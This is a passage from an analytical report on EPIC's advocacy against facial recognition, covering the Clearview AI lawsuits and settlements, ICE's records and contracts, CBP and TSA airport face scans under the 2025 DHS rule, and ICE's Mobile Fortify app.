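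In May 2021 Privacy International and three other European privacy groups complained about Clearview to authorities in five countries. They argued that Clearview did not qualify for the exception it needed under European law, because appearing in an online photo does not mean a person has "manifestly made public" the biometric data that Clearview computes from it. All five authorities found Clearview's practices unlawful. France, Italy and Greece each fined the company €20 million, and France added €5.2 million when Clearview did not comply with an order to stop. A British tribunal quashed a fine of about £7.5 million in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that UK data protection law applies to the company. EPIC did not bring these cases, which relied on a kind of general data protection law that the United States does not have.

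### The California suit

In California, activists and community groups sued Clearview in *Renderos v. Clearview AI*. They said it had exploited their likenesses for profit and invaded their privacy, and that its database exposed them to retaliation for criticizing police and ICE. Clearview responded with a motion under the state's anti-SLAPP law. A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit meant to silence someone through high legal costs, as when a developer sues residents for speaking against a project.

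The law lets a defendant seek dismissal at the start by showing that the claims arise from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The court then dismisses the case unless the plaintiffs show that they will probably win. Clearview argued that giving police information was protected speech that supported the government's deliberations. An early dismissal would have let the company avoid discovery, in which it might have had to hand over internal information about its product.

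Judge Evelio Grillo rejected the motion in November 2022. In the Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re* (2022), he divided Clearview's business into scraping photos, analyzing the faces, maintaining the database and selling to police. He saw nothing unlawful about the scraping or about selling to police. The suit centered on the analysis and the database, which he did not consider speech. He compared Clearview's sales to those of police cars and uniforms, and distinguished them from a bystander showing an officer a phone picture of a fleeing suspect. On privacy, he adopted a federal judge's reasoning that the plaintiffs' interest was in their biometric information, "not plaintiffs' mere photographs."

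Grillo accepted Clearview's premise that the photos are public but did not accept that the templates are too. This distinction is the most useful answer so far to what posting a photo permits. However, he had to decide only whether the suit could proceed, not whether making the templates was illegal.

Clearview appealed. In November 2024 EPIC, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Consumer Federation of America filed their joint brief for the activists. They said Clearview had turned a shield for citizens against companies into one for companies against citizens. Their main argument was that the suit fell within an exception for cases brought in the public interest. The exception has three conditions, and the groups said the suit met each:

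- The plaintiffs must seek no greater or different relief than the public would get. They wanted an order protecting all Californians.
- Success must enforce an important right and benefit the public. Millions of Californians were in the database.
- Private enforcement must be necessary and place a disproportionate burden on the plaintiffs. No public body in California had taken Clearview to court over these rights.

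The groups relied on two decisions in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had applied the exception to companies selling profiles of people. One decision was weak support because the court had already vacated it to rehear the case.

California's Court of Appeal ruled for the activists on May 22, 2025. EPIC's *Privacy Lawsuit Against Clearview AI is About Protecting People's Rights* (2024) had mistakenly named the Ninth Circuit as the court hearing the appeal. The state court held that "Clearview's purpose in offering a facial recognition service is a commercial one" (Bloomberg Law, 2025). It also noted that Clearview forbids customers to disclose its results, even in court. That condition is hard to reconcile with a claim to be contributing to public debate, and it makes it harder for a defendant to learn of a search and challenge it.

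This reasoning is closer to Grillo's than to the exception that EPIC's brief emphasized, so it is hard to credit the brief with the result. The ACLU of Northern California had also filed a brief on the same side. The opinion is unpublished, so other litigants in California generally cannot cite it as precedent.

The case then returned to the trial court, where the activists still have to prove their claims. For their constitutional claim, they must show a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion of that privacy. SCOCAblog's *Using Proposition 11 to revive California's privacy right*, which favors the activists, says the expectation may be the harder of the two to show for pictures that anyone could see. It reports that courts rejected 80% of claims under the state's constitutional privacy right between 2009 and 2021.

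### The settlements of 2022 and 2025

The ACLU obtained the main American restriction on Clearview by suing under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Clearview had already promised in early May 2020 to cancel its accounts with private companies, while trying to avoid an injunction in an earlier suit under the same law. The ACLU's settlement of May 2022 made a version of that promise binding nationwide by barring Clearview, with limited exceptions, from giving private companies or individuals access to its face database. The settlement also blocked access for state and local police in Illinois, but police elsewhere and federal agencies everywhere could keep using the database.

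EPIC's Jeramie Scott called the ACLU's settlement with Clearview "an important win for privacy" in EPIC's *Clearview to Restrict Private-Sector Use of Face-Scan Data* (2022). EPIC had contributed indirectly through its brief in *Patel v. Facebook*, which defended the right to sue under the Illinois law, on which the ACLU's case depended. EPIC had filed an FTC complaint against Facebook but does not appear to have filed one against Clearview. EPIC's *Clearview AI Banned From Selling Facial Recognition Database Access to Companies* (2022) lists the brief and a records lawsuit as the group's related work.

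A separate group of class actions, combined in a federal court in Chicago, ended in a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in Clearview because the company had too little cash for a conventional payout. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025 and estimated the stake at $51.75 million, based on a $225 million valuation from January 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025). Split equally among a hypothetical 100 million people, that would be about 52 cents each before legal fees. The settlement did not require Clearview to stop collecting faces.

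Coleman saw little opposition to the settlement. Class members had filed 16 objections and 1,008 requests to be left out, although notices had reached an estimated 70% of US adults, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition service, web scraping preserved with court approval*. So few objections are weak evidence that class members approved, for much the same reason that leaving Facebook's default unchanged was weak evidence of users' consent.

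The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia had opposed the deal before she approved it. Two class members, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed. Public Citizen, the consumer group representing them, objected that the settlement gave people a financial interest in the activity they had sued over and might pay them nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of states argued on appeal that, without an injunction, Clearview should at least offer the whole class a way to opt out.

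They won in July 2026, but on a narrower point. Hamilton (2026), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, found "no inherent substantive problems" with paying in equity or with leaving out an injunction. The court faulted the negotiations because nobody had separately represented the nationwide class, whose members would get one share each while members of certain state groups would get much more. None of the eight original class representatives had agreed to the deal. Lead counsel replaced them with four people who all belonged to the favored groups, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (2026). The court sent the case back, but its opinion leaves room for a new settlement that again lets Clearview keep scraping.

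State officials have also acted on their own. Vermont's attorney general, Charity Clark, refiled a consumer protection suit against the company in April 2025.

### What EPIC's records requests revealed about ICE

EPIC did its most distinctive work on federal use of Clearview, which the Illinois settlement did not cover. In March 2020, two months after its letter to the federal privacy oversight board, EPIC asked several agencies for records about Clearview. ICE did not answer in time, and EPIC sued it that October (EPIC, 2020). EPIC has obtained thousands of pages through the suit. The ACLU of Northern California and three immigrant rights groups made their own requests in October 2020 and sued in April 2021.

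ICE staff were worried about Clearview early on. In a September 2019 email released by EPIC (2022), one warned that the service touched on "hot button issues in privacy" and that the Department of Homeland Security's privacy office had been resisting similar tools. ICE went ahead anyway, and Scott (2022) says in *Is ICE Using Facial Recognition to Track People* that the agency was using Clearview before privacy officials had assessed it, although federal law requires an assessment first.

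Scott also highlighted an email with the subject line "ICE wants to use facial recognition to track people threatening its agents online" as a sign that ICE might have done so. But a subject line is thin evidence that anyone ran such a search, and this one reads like a news headline.

EPIC (2024) released talking points that ICE prepared in April 2020 for the publication of its privacy assessment. In them, ICE told staff that a match was only a lead, that agents could search only as part of an ongoing investigation, and that Clearview had been stopped from keeping the images ICE submitted. ICE also wrote that publishing the assessment would "help ICE defend itself against claims" that it neglected privacy. That motive does not make the safeguards false, but ICE's internal checking was not always rigorous. In July 2021 an ICE policy employee reviewed a draft reply to advocacy groups, which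 apparently stated that the deportation branch did not use Clearview. The employee had no edits, explaining that "we kind of have no choice but to believe them."

By November 2021, the privacy paperwork for a Clearview pilot in ICE's child exploitation unit had expired. Other units of Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal investigations branch, wanted to use Clearview, and a privacy analyst was arranging a meeting about expanding its use. Slides prepared for the White House the next month still described "a small number" of licenses for the child exploitation unit.

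The contracts no longer fit that description. In September 2024 ICE issued Clearview a purchase order worth up to about $1.1 million, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. A year later ICE signed a $9.2 million contract, committing $3.75 million at the outset. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) quotes the contract's purpose as supporting "a broad range of investigations", including finding and apprehending suspects. ICE's face-scanning phone app is a separate system that searches government photos.

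Investigating child exploitation remains the most persuasive use of Clearview, and a rule limiting searches to such cases would preserve much of the benefit that the company claims. Neither the Illinois settlement nor the July 2026 ruling imposes that limit on ICE, so Clearview can still sell searches to federal agencies for other purposes, including immigration enforcement.

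## Face scans at airports and their spread to immigration enforcement

ICE pays Clearview to search photos from the web, but the federal government also has its own very large collection of photos from passports, visas and border inspections. Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use facial recognition on travelers at airports. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses it when people enter or leave the country, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses it at security checkpoints. The agencies say they are confirming the identity of people who would have to prove it anyway. EPIC doubts that travelers can freely refuse, or that the government will use the photos only to confirm identity.

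### How the two airport systems work

Before an international flight, CBP uses the airline's passenger list to collect photos of the travelers from passport and visa applications and earlier inspections. Its Traveler Verification Service turns these into a small gallery of face templates. A camera at the gate or inspection booth photographs each traveler, and the service searches the gallery for a match. This is one-to-many identification, though among hundreds of people instead of millions. CBP has no passenger list for people who cross the land border on foot, so it compares their faces with the photos in their documents when it can. If the software finds no match, an officer or airline employee checks the passport by eye.

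US citizens may decline the scan and ask for a manual check. DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure*, a rule issued in October 2025, gives noncitizens no such right, even if they are children or permanent residents. In the rule, the department promises to discard citizens' photos within 12 hours, except those of members of Global Entry, a program for pre-approved travelers. Other travelers' photos stay in the matching service for up to 14 days. CBP also sends them to a department-wide biometric database, which keeps some records for up to 75 years.

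In TSA's simpler standard check, a camera photographs the passenger, and software compares the photo with the one on the passenger's identity document (Cope and Ladun, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, 2026). This is one-to-one verification, and any passenger may decline it and show an officer the document instead. TSA deletes the photo after a match, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), but it can set the system to log data for testing.

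### The agencies' case

CBP's project responds to a series of statutes, beginning in 1996, that require DHS to build an automated system to record noncitizens' arrivals and departures and confirm their identities with biometrics. CBP has taken biometrics from some arriving noncitizens since 2004, but it had no comprehensive way to do so when people left. Without one, it is harder to tell who has overstayed. DHS estimated that about 854,000 people who had arrived by air or sea and were due to leave in fiscal year 2022 overstayed, or 3.67% of arrivals.

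CBP tested fingerprints and iris scans for departures too. Both were slower than face scans and needed more expensive equipment. The government also had few iris scans on file to compare with new ones, whereas it already had photos of nearly everyone. A face scan can also call up a traveler's record without a passport scan, and CBP estimates that this saves cruise lines about 75 minutes per ship arrival.

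In the 2025 rule, CBP put the net cost at about $70 million a year but said it could not quantify the security benefits. A face comparison can expose someone traveling on another person's genuine passport, and CBP's older figures list seven impostors caught at airports and 285 at land crossings. But catching impostors is a weak argument for galleries, because DHS itself wrote that the best tool against passport fraud is to compare travelers with the digital photos in their own passports, which requires no gallery.

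CBP says its system matches more than 98% of travelers and makes false matches 0.02% of the time. On a flight of 300 people, a 98% match rate would leave six for someone to check by hand. CBP attributes this performance to good cameras, proper lighting and "a very small gallery of high-quality images." These are reasonable grounds for trusting the system at a departure gate, but they do not apply in other settings.

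### What EPIC's records requests showed

EPIC sued CBP under the Freedom of Information Act for records of the entry and exit program, and in 2017 it obtained a report on border tests. According to EPIC, neither iris scans nor face recognition performed at a "satisfactory" level in those tests. EPIC's *Inspector General Report* (2018) cited a finding by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general that US citizens had the lowest rate of confirmed matches at airports. Both findings are old, and CBP's more recent figures are much better.

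Documents that EPIC obtained through a lawsuit in 2018 were more damaging to the claim that citizens could easily refuse face scans. CBP had written a detailed procedure for travelers who opted out but had not described it to the public. Travelers at a gate could see a sign mentioning "alternative procedures" without knowing what they would have to do.

Another document, about a 2015 CBP test at Dulles airport near Washington, helped both CBP and EPIC. The test used one-to-one matching, comparing travelers with the photos in their electronic passports. EPIC later wrote that CBP had found the test an "overwhelming success", though the sentence EPIC cited in a footnote called it only "a success". EPIC could still point to a less intrusive method that CBP had tried and liked.

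### EPIC's objections and the 2025 rule

EPIC had commented on CBP's plans for vehicles in July 2018 and on TSA's PreCheck program, which offers approved travelers faster screening, in June 2020. It set out its case most fully that December, in response to CBP's proposal to photograph all noncitizens on arrival and departure and to remove a limit that confined exit scans to pilot programs at no more than 15 air and sea ports.

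EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020) relied heavily on a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The GAO had found that some signs were missing, obscured or contradictory, and that staff at a call center did not know where Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was using face recognition. Some travelers said officers or airline staff had told them they could face extra scrutiny or be denied boarding if they opted out.

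EPIC also doubted that CBP could keep the photos safe. In 2019, hackers broke into Perceptics, a CBP subcontractor that had downloaded about 184,000 traveler images in violation of department rules. At least 19 of the images ended up on the dark web. CBP's airline partners had to delete traveler photos promptly, but CBP did not audit an airline until March 2020, about three years after the first airlines joined.

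EPIC then argued more broadly that nobody can meaningfully consent to face recognition at a border. Travelers are in a hurry, the risks are vague, and the alternative may be slower. If that is right, better signs would not solve the problem. As a fallback, EPIC proposed using only one-to-one matching and never storing the images. It said this would greatly reduce the danger of "mission creep", in which an agency finds new uses for data it already has.

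DHS received 320 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it in October 2025 "without substantive modification." The rule took effect on December 26. CBP, which had accepted the GAO's recommendations, fixed some of the problems over those five years. It updated its website, a change DHS credited to the recommendations, and began checking signs periodically. By January 2024 it had conducted 14 assessments of its partners, and it reported finding none that kept photos in violation of its terms. DHS conceded in the rule that some places might still lack adequate signs, and that some citizens said they had faced trouble after declining a face scan.

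DHS replied that one-to-one matching would require airlines to buy passport readers, make boarding take longer, and give CBP more information about travelers. The cost and delay are real objections. The privacy objection is weaker because it assumes that airlines would send the passport data to CBP, while EPIC had in mind a machine that compared two photos and kept neither. DHS rejected a similar suggestion to delete the biometrics and keep only a record of the crossing, saying that the statutes require it to compare biometric data.

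Other commenters questioned whether Congress had authorized face scans. DHS cited the entry and exit statutes and its general power to gather evidence about anyone crossing the border. The statutes are good authority for scanning noncitizens, but they do not require a biometric record of citizens. To scan citizens, CBP depends on the general power and on citizens' right to decline. CBP says it has no plans "at this time" to make citizens take part.

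DHS also denied building a surveillance system. It said CBP uses visible cameras only where an identity check already exists, and does not use security camera footage. That description of the cameras is fair, but it leaves out most of the concerns about the database that stores the photos. Other federal agencies and foreign partners may obtain the stored photos for purposes listed in DHS's privacy notices. The new regulation also allows officials to photograph departing noncitizens to determine identity "or for other lawful purposes." EPIC's comments had understated this risk by mentioning only the 14-day storage of noncitizens' photos, and not the database that can keep them for decades.

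CBP may extend face scans to people in private cars next, and is testing whether it can match drivers and passengers against galleries of stored photos. In October 2024, EPIC commented again on face scans of people in vehicles. Under the 2025 rule, CBP must publish details and invite comments when it moves to large-scale use.

### TSA and the 2026 audit

TSA's standard check has the design EPIC preferred, so it is a useful test of how much that design protects people. EPIC had predicted that one-to-one matching would virtually eliminate the risk of a data breach, as long as the photos were not kept.

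The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) began reviewing face recognition in aviation in June 2019, and EPIC and its allies lobbied the board in 2020. The board's work on TSA led to a staff report almost six years after the review began, *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025). According to EPIC, the staff found that DHS's chief privacy officer had never carried out a required review of TSA's compliance with department policy. They recommended regular independent audits with public results and a comprehensive privacy assessment.

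The department's inspector general was already conducting an audit. A bipartisan group of senators had requested an investigation in November 2024, and DHS OIG (2025) told Senator Jeff Merkley that it had announced the audit on January 21, 2025. The office said it considers requests from Congress, hotline complaints and reports from outside groups when choosing projects. EPIC's years of criticism may therefore have contributed, but the senators' request is more directly linked to the audit.

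The inspector general published a summary in September 2026 and classified the detailed findings. Cope and Ladun reported that the summary identified a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' data. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) specified that a vendor could extract images of passports and driver's licenses without TSA's knowledge. According to CaraComp's *TSA Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the problem arose during repairs, and TSA could not confirm that the contractor had erased its copies. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, also reported a finding in TSA's favor, that the agency had promptly deleted routine checkpoint photos.

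The audit therefore supports TSA's promise about the photos it takes at the checkpoint, but shows that the promise was too narrow, because the equipment also held images of passengers' identity documents. EPIC was probably right that one-to-one matching is safer, because it needs no central gallery, but it underestimated the remaining risk. Contractors were also the weak point in 2019, when Perceptics took CBP's images without setting off an alarm.

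### Mobile Fortify

In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE officers were using Mobile Fortify, a phone app developed by CBP, to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. The app's face search relied on the CBP system that ordinarily photographs people entering and leaving the country, according to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. A leaked email told deportation officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know," according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

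This closely resembles the mission creep EPIC warned about in 2020. CBP had defended its cameras as a way to check travelers where they already expected to show identification, but Mobile Fortify lets an officer scan a stranger's face on the street with a phone.

Citizens also lost safeguards when face scans spread from airports to immigration enforcement. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* described an internal DHS document stating that people could not decline a scan and that the government would keep the photos for 15 years, regardless of citizenship. When a citizen agrees to a scan at an airport gate, CBP is supposed to discard the photo within 12 hours.

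If CBP had used only one-to-one matching at airports, as EPIC preferred, it would not have built a ready-made matching service for travelers, and fewer recent photos would have entered the database. But the government would still have had photos from visas, passports and immigration cases, and ICE could have sought another way to search them.

The accuracy figures from airports are also of little use for judging face scans on the street. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on government databases holding more than 1.2 billion face images. An individual search may not cover all of them, but it could still compare a photo with far more faces than one flight's gallery contains, and photos taken on the street are likely to be worse than those taken at airports.

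On November 25, 2025, EPIC and 24 other groups asked DHS's chief privacy officer to end ICE's use of face recognition in the field. They cited reports that ICE agents could treat a match as a definitive finding about someone's immigration status even when other evidence contradicted it. A 2023 department directive had barred agencies from using face identification as the sole basis for enforcement, but the groups did not know whether it was still in force. They asked DHS to clarify this and to release any privacy analysis it had done of the app.

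The letter, EPIC (2025), was persuasive on the missing privacy assessment. DHS had stated in its own paperwork that the app required one, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE had decided that existing documents were enough. One of those documents covered people ICE was already investigating or trying to deport, but not passersby whom an officer decided to scan.

The letter had less evidence of actual errors. Its one example of a misidentified citizen came from an April 2025 news report, which it did not connect to Mobile Fortify. It also cited videos of agents pointing phones at protesters as evidence that ICE "may already be using" the app to monitor them. Bloomberg News later gave this concern more support, reporting that agents had pulled images from the database while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

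DHS said in the paperwork that its existing privacy rules already covered the app. The app could also help officers identify people they lawfully stop, and a quick, accurate search could spare a citizen a trip to a detention center. That benefit depends on officers accepting other evidence when the search goes wrong. CBP and TSA both look at identity documents when a match is in doubt, and ICE could adopt the same rule without giving up the app.

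Courts have begun to examine these tools but have not yet settled whether ICE may use them this way. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reported that testimony and court findings in a federal case in Oregon linked a face recognition tool and a mapping app to street arrests in late 2025. In Kentucky, a federal judge ruled on November 6, 2026, that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. The ruling, described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), allowed a wrongly jailed man to continue his suit against a local detective. It does not bind ICE because it concerned a criminal arrest by city police, but its reasoning could be used against any officer who treated a match as conclusive.

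Data also moves from ICE back to the border. In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, Kimery (2026) used court records from Maine to show how CBP can use ICE's files on individuals to screen travelers. An encounter with ICE inside the country could therefore affect how officers later treat someone at an airport.

In February 2026, EPIC endorsed the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, a bill in Congress. In June, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech To Thousands* (2026) reported that ICE planned to give its face recognition tool to thousands of police officers. Some of them may work in cities that ban police from using face recognition, and it is unclear whether those bans would stop a local officer from using a federal app.
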